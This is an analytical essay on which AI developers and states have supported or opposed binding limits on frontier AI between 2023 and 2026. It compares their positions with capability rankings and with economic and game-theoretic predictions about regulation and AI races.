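# Who wants binding limits on AI? Leading and trailing developers and states, 2023–2026

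## Kinds of binding restraint, and who leads and trails

A binding restraint on artificial intelligence is a limit on developing or releasing AI systems that is enforced by law or treaty. A company's own promise to test its models, or to stop at some level of danger, is not binding because the company can withdraw it. Between 2023 and 2026, governments in Washington, Brussels, Beijing and elsewhere proposed many legal limits and enacted some, while the companies that build the most capable systems argued for some and lobbied against others. These positions may depend on who is ahead, either because leaders want rules that keep others behind or because those who trail want rules that hold the leader back. Testing either explanation requires establishing what each rule would do and who was ahead at the time.

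Most of the rules in dispute concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the frontier model in March 2023, but by 2026 anyone could download a far better one. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

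After training a model, a developer can keep the file of weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their best models. These models are called closed. The developer can instead publish the weights so that anyone can run or alter the model, as DeepSeek has mostly done and Meta did for years. A court can order a company to switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall open weights once thousands of people have copies, so a rule for open-weight models has to work before release to have much effect.

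### The instruments

The lightest instrument is a disclosure duty. It requires developers, usually only large ones, to tell a regulator or the public certain facts, such as that a big training run is under way, how they test for danger, or what went wrong in a serious incident. Depending on the fact, they must report it before training, at release or within days of the incident. The duty does not by itself stop them from training or releasing a model. For frontier developers, the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mostly imposed duties of this type. It required them to report large training runs and the results of safety tests, but gave officials no power to block either the training or the release of a model.

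Mandatory testing goes further by requiring the developer to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or to let an outside body check it, normally before release and again after big changes. How much this restrains the developer depends on what follows a bad result. If the developer only has to record the result, testing is a more burdensome form of disclosure, but if a bad result blocks the release, the requirement is close to a licence.

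Licensing makes it illegal to train or release a covered model without official permission, and it binds everyone, including newcomers. If only release requires a licence, a company can still train a dangerous model and use it in-house, where thieves might also steal it. Requiring a licence for training lets the regulator stop such a model from being built, but the regulator has to decide before anyone knows what the model can do.

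A pause stops developers from training models beyond a given level, either for a set time or until conditions are met. It starts on a fixed date, whatever stage a developer's next model has reached, and binds anyone who would otherwise cross the level. In practice that means the leaders first, while trailing developers can keep working until they reach the same level. Pacing slows the improvement of capabilities without stopping development, for instance by capping how much compute each new generation may add, and it binds for as long as the rule lasts. If the same limit on pace applies to everyone, the gaps between developers stay roughly as they are, but a limit on the leader alone closes them. A national version of either measure binds only developers within reach of that country's law, so advocates of a pause tend to want a treaty.

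A compute threshold demands nothing on its own. It is a trigger, which decides which models fall under any of these duties.

### How a compute threshold works

A law names a number of operations, and if training a model takes more than that, the duties apply. The developer can work out beforehand whether it will. For most language models a good approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

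where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The product is 3.8 × 10^25, the same figure that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists for it.

Much of the appeal of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it.

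The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2024) estimated that a training run would cost about $10 million at the EU threshold and $100 million at the US one. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million but that many companies had spent $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more firms than it expected. He appears to have been right about Mistral, though only narrowly, since Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold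 by the end of 2028.

GPT-4's training used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and about a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26. Of the models Epoch AI has estimates for, the first to exceed 10^26 were xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, after the American order had been revoked.

Developers keep learning to train more capable models with less compute, which is a problem for any fixed compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the European threshold, yet it is far more capable than GPT-4, which is over the threshold. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI, had already cited growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

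Developers may also be able to avoid a compute threshold by splitting training between data centres. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, reads one clause of the US order as counting a run of 10^26 operations only if it took place in a single data centre with very fast networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. (At full capacity, such a centre would finish the run in just under twelve days.) Fenwick points to research at Google and elsewhere on training across several sites, which might let a frontier model escape such a condition.

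### How to tell who is ahead

The usual yardstick is the benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a score. Single benchmarks do not last. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which every good model scores near the top and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by stitching many benchmarks together. For all models and all benchmarks at once, Epoch fits curves of the form

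expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Two models that never sat the same test become comparable through others that sat both. The scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To give a feel for it, when the index began, five points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it.

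The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can train towards well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index overstates their models' capabilities. Scores also shift as new results come in, so a lead of a point or two means little. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, stood at 155.1 in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models and at 152.6 in its September 2026 data.

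More compute does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times what OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels these estimates speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher.

Revenue tracks capability even less closely. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, took in only $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. Yet in June 2026 Z.ai released what was probably the best open-weight model in the world. Meta has one of the world's largest advertising businesses, but at the end of 2025 its best model was 22 ECI points behind OpenAI's. Revenue still matters for the politics of restraint, because companies with more of it can more easily afford to comply with a rule.

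Reputable measures can disagree about how close a model is to the frontier. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was at the frontier by some measures and well short of it by others. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding and tied Sol on text generally on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 on its own index. On the ECI the gap was five points. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British and American government institutes tested K3 on hacking, found that it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did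 so in 20 on average.

### Ranks from 2023 to 2026

The table shows each developer's highest ECI score among models it had released by the date given, using data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Bold marks the leader.

| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **126.2** | **142.7** | **155.1** | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 121.1 | 134.3 | 150.0 | **162.5** |
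| Google | 116.9 | 135.2 | 153.1 | 157.1 |
| Meta | 113.6 | 129.0 | 133.0 | 155.2 |
| xAI | no score | 130.8 | 146.9 | 156.2 |
| Mistral | 118.0 | 128.8 | 135.3 | 142.5 |
| DeepSeek | 95.6 (a coding model) | 133.1 | 146.5 | 155.2 |
| Alibaba | 112.6 | 129.1 | 144.8 | 156.4 |
| Moonshot | no score | no score | 146.1 | 157.3 |

OpenAI led in 2023. Its GPT-4 kept the top score until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it in February 2024, the longest lead in Epoch AI's record. The ranking of the other companies that year is uncertain, because the error margins are several points either way and the data include no score for Gemini Ultra, the larger model that Google announced in December 2023. The best Chinese score at that point was 117.0, from 01.AI, a start-up that is no longer a contender.

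Year-end figures don't show some short leads. Anthropic led again from June to September 2024. Google led for about two weeks in spring 2025 and three weeks late that year. In August 2026 Anthropic's margin over OpenAI was under a point, which is a tie. On this record, OpenAI counts as leading throughout, and Anthropic and Google count as leading from 2024.

In July 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored one point below the best model. By the end of 2025 Meta had fallen behind even Mistral, and it recovered in 2026 with Muse Spark, which it kept closed. xAI is six to twelve points behind the leader at each date in the table for which it has a score, but it came much closer between those dates. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was within a point of the best model until GPT-5 came out a month later. Mistral was close to most other developers in 2023 but has clearly trailed since 2025,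 by about 20 points.

Newer models arrived in the autumn of 2026. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests AI agents on tax work with a strict pass mark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first, passing 10.8% of attempts. The best entries from Meta, xAI and OpenAI follow at 6%, 5% and 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 3.2%. Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max pass none. Tax work is a poor proxy for general capability, and with pass rates this low the order in the middle could easily be chance, but Anthropic is at the top here too, and Mistral at the bottom.

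### The gap between the United States and China

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, although American private investment was 23 times larger ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. The Stanford finding draws on Arena scores, according to Rogelberg (2026). Arena ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them is hard to turn into a lead of any definite size.

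The gap is easier to interpret in months, counted as the time between a Chinese model's release and that of the first American model to reach the same level. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K3's lag is shorter than that average, at four to five months, because its score falls between those of OpenAI's best models of February and March 2026.

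Tests that developers have not seen show longer lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. The estimates differ because they rely on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its list of tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so its figure deserves more weight than the company's. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, also found longer lags on private tests, with open models eight to ten months behind closed ones, compared with four to six months on public tests.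 This comparison is relevant to China because Chinese companies now make most of the best open-weight models.

The lag also varies by skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched an OpenAI model six months older in overall capability and an Anthropic model only four months older in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by four to five months on narrow cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in 2025.

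Epoch AI's data support two estimates of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months and eight points behind. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points is closer to seven months. In the newest estimate, from late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Chinese models falling up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Excluding DeepSeek's own claim, the estimates for 2026 range from four to nine months.

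## What theory predicts leaders and laggards will accept

A common suspicion about AI policy is that whoever is ahead wants restraint because it protects their lead. Nobody can test that idea as it stands, because some rules preserve a lead and others erase it. Self-interest gives at least five separate predictions:

1. Leaders favour rules with fixed costs, such as licences and audits, and smaller rivals oppose them.
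2. The leader favours a freeze that keeps every developer where it is, and those behind oppose it.
3. Those behind favour a cap at the present frontier, because they can still catch up, and the leader opposes it.
4. Developers above a compute threshold resist it, and those below tolerate it.
5. A leading state refuses limits that it cannot verify in other states, and accepts mutual limits more readily as its lead shrinks.

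### A worked example

Suppose that a leader's capability stands at 100 and a rival's at 80, and that each gains 10 points a month, so the rival is two months behind. This is where they would stand after six months:

| Rule | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 160 | 140 | 20 |
| Freeze | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Half speed for everyone | 130 | 110 | 20 |

Under the cap, the rival closes the gap in two months, and then both developers wait. The freeze leaves the gap at 20 points, and the leader sells the best product for six extra months. Pacing at half speed also leaves the gap at 20 points, but the rival needs four months to cover them instead of two.

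A proposed pause can work as either a cap or a freeze. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This would have capped developers at OpenAI's level, so prediction 3 applies rather than prediction 2. A freeze is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a regulator would have to stop the rival from building something the leader already sells.

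If a licence costs every developer $10 million to obtain and comply with, that is 0.1% of revenue for a leader that takes in $10 billion and 20% for a rival that takes in $50 million.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives the classic reason to expect leaders to welcome such a licence. The economist argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. A powerful industry may lobby for rules rather than cash, he explained, because a subsidy would attract newcomers to share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. He pointed to the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that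 he never used the phrase in the article.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. In the paper's model, a dominant firm faces many small competitors. When the competitors' costs go up, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It need not lose money first, as it would in a price war, and the competitors need not go bankrupt. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost does. In the example above, a price rise of just over 0.1% would be enough if the leader's sales held up.

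But a flat fee might not move prices. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applied the theory to regulation and showed that prices follow marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A $10 million licence does not change a rival's cost of serving another customer, so it can raise prices only by driving rivals out or deterring new ones. *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) notes that the traditional theory concentrates on variable costs, and treats fixed costs separately. Prediction 1 is therefore most plausible when the fee is large enough to determine whether a competitor enters. OpenAI could not use a $10 million licence to hold back Google or Meta, which could easily afford it.

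According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler's theory also has trouble explaining where new regulation comes from, because industries oppose new rules so often. Stigler accepted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, for example, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%. The equivalent in AI law is an exemption for smaller developers, which a compute threshold often provides.

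Predictions 1 and 4 diverge under an exemption of this kind. Suppose the $10 million licence applies only above a threshold that corresponds to a capability of 90. The leader has to pay and the rival does not, so the leader has no competitive reason to want the licence. Under prediction 4, it should resist. A month later the rival reaches 90 and owes a fifth of its revenue. The licence now burdens the rival as prediction 1 describes, but it affects only competitors that have reached the threshold. Small developers that never expect to reach it have little reason to care about the licence.

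The strongest opposition should come from a developer with modest revenue whose models are just above the threshold or about to cross it. Mistral was roughly in that position under the EU threshold. No model with a known compute estimate crossed the higher American threshold while the 2023 order was in force. Prediction 4 therefore implies little resistance to it, except from developers that expected to cross it soon.

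A leader that supports a licence may have more than one reason. Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives the standard illustration. Baptists support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they want less drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they want the customers. People who sincerely fear dangerous AI and companies that would profit from a licence can likewise end up in the same coalition, and a company can belong to both groups. Support for a rule therefore cannot prove critics' charge of regulatory capture against the leading AI companies.

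Salop and colleagues offer a stricter test. They argue that the desire to profit at rivals' expense cannot explain a rule that could not plausibly raise rivals' costs. By this test, that desire could not explain a leader's support for a licence that exempted all its weaker rivals. Such support would also count against prediction 4. Leaders lobbying against flat-cost rules, or small rivals asking for them, would be evidence against prediction 1.

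If developers far below a threshold campaigned against that threshold, this would also be evidence against Prediction 4. They might fear that legislators would lower the threshold later, but using that explanation freely would make the prediction almost impossible to refute.

### Freezes, caps and the ladder

The case for predictions 2 and 3 is mostly the arithmetic in the table, which assumes that the rival improves at the same speed whatever the leader does. In practice, trailing developers learn from those ahead of them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of two countries. Part of the follower's monthly progress, a, comes from its own research. The rest comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, and equals a fraction δ of the gap G. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

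T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose that, of the rival's 10 points a month, eight come from diffusion and two from its own research. Then δ is 0.4, and the rival needs four months to reach a leader held at 100, twice as long as in the table, because there is less left to learn as it gets closer. A leader whose rivals depend heavily on its work therefore has less to fear from a cap.

Conversely, a freeze is less safe for the leader than the table suggests. In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. Both countries keep acquiring chips during a mutual pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap stayed the same. Gan took the starting figures from another group's scenario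 and calls the results illustrative.

States that trail have an older argument against a freeze. *Kicking Away the Ladder* (Chang, 2002) takes its title from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who complained that Britain had grown rich behind tariffs and then preached free trade to countries that were still developing. Chang argues that the United States did the same. It was the most heavily protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War, and it adopted free trade once it was the leading economy. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, which left its firms free to copy foreign inventions.

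Chang wrote about tariffs and patents, so his argument applies to AI only by analogy. Today's leaders built their first frontier models before any licence or cap existed, and latecomers might have to build theirs under both. The analogy fits a freeze better than a cap at the frontier, which it fits badly because such a cap lets latecomers reach the leader's current level. Even a rule that kept latecomers from catching up could still be justified if the AI it prevented them from building was dangerous enough.

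Prediction 2 would fail if a leader turned down an enforceable freeze that bound everyone, or if a trailing developer asked for one. Prediction 3 would fail if a leader proposed a cap at its own level, or if trailing developers opposed one. The exception is a trailing developer that is improving fast enough to overtake the leader. If the rival in the example gained 15 points a month, it would overtake the leader in four months, and a cap would prevent that.

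A developer whose rank has changed is more informative than one that has always led or always trailed, because its position should change with its rank if self-interest drives that position, but stay much the same if conviction does.

### Agreements between rival states

The best-known formal model of an AI race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by skimping on precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for the enmity between them. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the top team wins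 and chooses

s = Δ/e,

where Δ is its lead over the second team and s cannot exceed 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. At full enmity (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.8 runs a 20% risk of disaster, and a team with a lead of 0.2 runs an 80% risk.

Armstrong and colleagues did not ask who would accept regulation, but their model implies that a leader has more to gain from a binding rule when the race is close. If an enforced rule made every team fully safe, the top team would still win, without risking a disaster. Its chance of success would rise by 20 percentage points with the large lead and by 80 with the small one, which agrees with the second half of prediction 5.

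In the model, openness about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. An agreement that relied on inspection would tend to reveal the teams' capabilities.

Whether states would keep to such a rule is a separate question. Sceptics often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation becomes more stable once both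 countries think the risks of rushing outweigh the value of being first. But the two countries in their model are identical, so neither is a leader or a laggard.

A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how one game can turn into the other. If neither side builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), both get nothing. A side that builds it while the other holds back gains W, unless it loses control of the system, which happens with probability q and costs it D. Breaking a mutual pause is then worthwhile only if

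(1 − q) × W > q × D.

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the temptation disappears once q passes 10%.

The post adds that, if the risk is low enough, the side more likely to win may prefer a race to a mutual pause. With the same numbers, and with defeat as bad as victory is good, a side with a three-in-four chance of winning would rather race if q is below about 5%, because a pause would mean giving up a victory it expects. As its lead shrinks, it loses that reason to refuse a pause, in line with prediction 5.

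*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite result for the leader. In its model, a moratorium doesn't change each state's chance of eventually winning, so a leader can pause without giving up its advantage. A state will join a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least a certain number of times as bad as a safe win would be good. The paper's formulas imply that this number is about 1.6 for two equal states if the winner takes everything, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and uncertainty is at the lower of the levels plotted. If one state instead has a 73% chance of winning when both behave alike, the number falls to 0.4 for that state and rises to 2.8 for the laggard.

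As its lead shrinks, this leader becomes harder to persuade and the laggard becomes easier. Because a mutual pause needs both of them, it is still easiest to agree on when they are level. In the unequal case, rank matters only if the states put the multiple between 0.4 and 2.8. Above that range both would keep to a mutual pause, and below it both would race. The exact figures depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

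The two models disagree about the leader because a pause means something different in each. A leader that is far ahead should be fairly open to a temporary halt that preserves its position and much less open to a permanent ban. As its rivals catch up, it gives up less by accepting a ban, and a temporary halt preserves less of a lead. The second half of prediction 5 is therefore sound for agreements that cancel the contest but doubtful for those that only postpone it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes no position on this, but notes that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next.

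The first half of the prediction, about verification, has firmer support. In Gan's scenario, a leader that restrains only itself can make the world less safe. A ceiling on its monthly risk lowers the chance that its own models cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because a less careful follower catches up when the models are most dangerous. Two countries can sustain a mutual pause only if each gains at least as much from cooperating as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, this holds for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

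In Gan's model, close rivals need more monitoring because each has less time to respond if the other cheats. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A shrinking lead could therefore make a state keener on mutual limits but less able to rely on them. The model cannot show whether the leader would want a pause, because it assumes that both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race.

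Inspectors might also face states determined to evade their checks, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for the possibility that such states would spend billions of dollars doing so. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when cheating first does the least to improve a state's chance of winning.

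Prediction 5 would fail if a leading state signed limits it could not check, or if it became less willing to accept a permanent mutual ban as its lead over its rival shrank. A refusal to sign unverifiable limits is only weak evidence for the prediction, because a state that wants no limits can use the lack of verification as an excuse. Its response to an offer of real inspections would be much better evidence.

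## OpenAI, Microsoft and Google: calls for licensing, retreat and return

OpenAI's rank hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but its position on binding rules changed twice. In May 2023 it called for licensing. In March 2025 it offered voluntary testing in return for protection from state laws, and in June 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory tests that could not stop a release. Microsoft, its largest investor, first proposed an even stricter licensing plan. Google, which had opposed a new AI regulator in 2023, designed one in 2026.

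### The 2023 proposals

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a federal agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards, and outside auditors would check compliance. Altman did not name a threshold. He said compute would be the easiest measure, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help to create new biological agents. He also said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

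Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect AI efforts above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three founders warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They also compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would probably not have covered even GPT-4.

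The post also contained an early proposal for pacing AI development. The founders suggested that governments could merge the leading efforts into one project, or that everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year.

The exemptions weaken the charge that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors, under the test that Salop and colleagues proposed. The licence could still have deterred a start-up that hoped to reach the frontier, because the start-up would have needed an agency's permission just as it became a threat. That effect is closer to the control over entry that Stigler described. OpenAI's support for licensing counts against Prediction 4, that developers above a threshold resist it, since OpenAI would have been among the first to cross any threshold. That evidence is weaker because nobody had specified the threshold, which made it easier to support.

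Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on 25 May. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), the blueprint proposed a new regulator that would license powerful models before deployment, as well as the data centres used to train them. Developers would give notice of large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would need "safety brakes" to disengage a misbehaving system. Microsoft ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, so the plan would have bound its own business, though a small cloud company would have found the same licence harder to afford.

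Google opposed AI licensing. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that the National Institute of Standards and Technology should advise existing regulators, and it argued against a "Department of AI". Under this approach, banking regulators would oversee a bank's use of a model and health regulators a hospital's, but no developer, large or small, would need a license to train or release one.

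Google may have resisted the licence OpenAI supported because it was behind. At the end of 2023, its best model with a score trailed OpenAI's by about nine points. The fee probably didn't worry a company of Google's size, but delay might have mattered more to one trying to catch up. Google also had long experience with the existing regulators, however, and its stance may have had nothing to do with rank.

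### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

By August 2024, OpenAI had become less enthusiastic about regulation. It opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and argued that such rules should be set at the federal level. In March 2025, it was not asking the federal government to set them.

*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared companies' proposals for the Trump administration's AI action plan and found that OpenAI now wanted a narrow, voluntary framework that would override state laws. State legislatures were then considering more than 700 AI bills. Under OpenAI's plan, a company that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) review its models could receive "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier security, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that avoiding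 state rules should be part of the incentive to take part. But Meyer pointed out that most of the top developers, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration similar tests. OpenAI had not asked for anything in return for that earlier promise.

In May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate again. A senator asked how harmful a European-style system of prior government approval would be, and Altman, who had proposed a form of prior approval two years earlier, answered that it would be disastrous.

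Google had asked for less regulation to begin with. It too asked for preemption, but it accepted federal rules if they covered specific applications and did not make developers responsible for other people's misuse of their tools. It also wanted an international norm that only a company's home government could evaluate its models in depth.

Microsoft had not published its full submission when Meyer made the comparison, but its president, Brad Smith, had written about chip exports. He wanted more countries to have uncapped access to American AI chips. He also wanted officials to enforce a rule that the most advanced chips could go only to data centres certified by the US government, which would stop Chinese companies from renting them through small providers in Asia and the Middle East. Microsoft had kept part of its 2023 idea, the official approval of data centres, and now wanted to apply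 it to foreign competitors in the cloud business. Google, which also sells cloud computing, called the wider export rule a disproportionate burden on American providers.

OpenAI cited China as the main reason for its change. It told the White House that DeepSeek had shown America's lead was not wide and was narrowing, and that a patchwork of state laws would make that lead harder to keep. The company also suggested a global ban on chips from the Chinese firm Huawei and on Chinese models that created security or privacy risks.

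The capability index only partly supports this argument. The best Chinese model was 9.2 points behind OpenAI's at the end of 2023 and still 9.6 points behind at the end of 2024. DeepSeek's R1 called that lead into question, but DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, so we cannot tell from the timing whether OpenAI was responding to China or to the new president.

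The change of government affected how companies talked. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) says the top AI companies moved from begging for regulation to promoting growth and victory over China. Lehane spoke of the administration's focus on economic competitiveness. OpenAI led other developers both when it asked for licences and when it asked for regulatory relief, so its rank cannot explain the reversal. By the time it asked for relief, a White House hostile to regulation had replaced a receptive one, and the states had become the most likely source of binding rules.

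### Reverse federalism and the return to Washington

At an international AI summit in India in February 2026, Altman again called for regulation, and urgently. He said the world might need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator*, 2026).

In the United States, OpenAI had stopped waiting for Congress and adopted a plan that Lehane called "reverse federalism". States would pass closely matching laws on frontier safety until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress would then adopt, overriding state laws on the same risks. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), OpenAI adopted the plan as a backup when the industry's push for friendly federal legislation foundered, and its aim was to get laws the industry could live with. Even so, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of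 OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed the Illinois approach, which includes mandatory outside audits.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said each state law should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. California had supplied the disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added verification. Lehane warned states against "mission creep" into national security decisions and highly technical reviews of models.

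OpenAI set out its federal proposals on 2 June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It now wanted enforceable duties to assess severe risks, protect model weights, report incidents and submit to annual audits. In 2025 it had sought liability protection in return for voluntary tests, but it now opposed "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility and wanted preemption to follow a comprehensive federal law. It repeated that condition the next day in its policy agenda, which again endorsed the three state laws (OpenAI, 2026). The heaviest duties would fall on the most capable models and the largest developers, while start-ups building products on those models would face no unnecessary barriers.

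One reason OpenAI gave for acting was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. OpenAI said it could see early signs of this process and expected it to intensify competition between companies and between countries.

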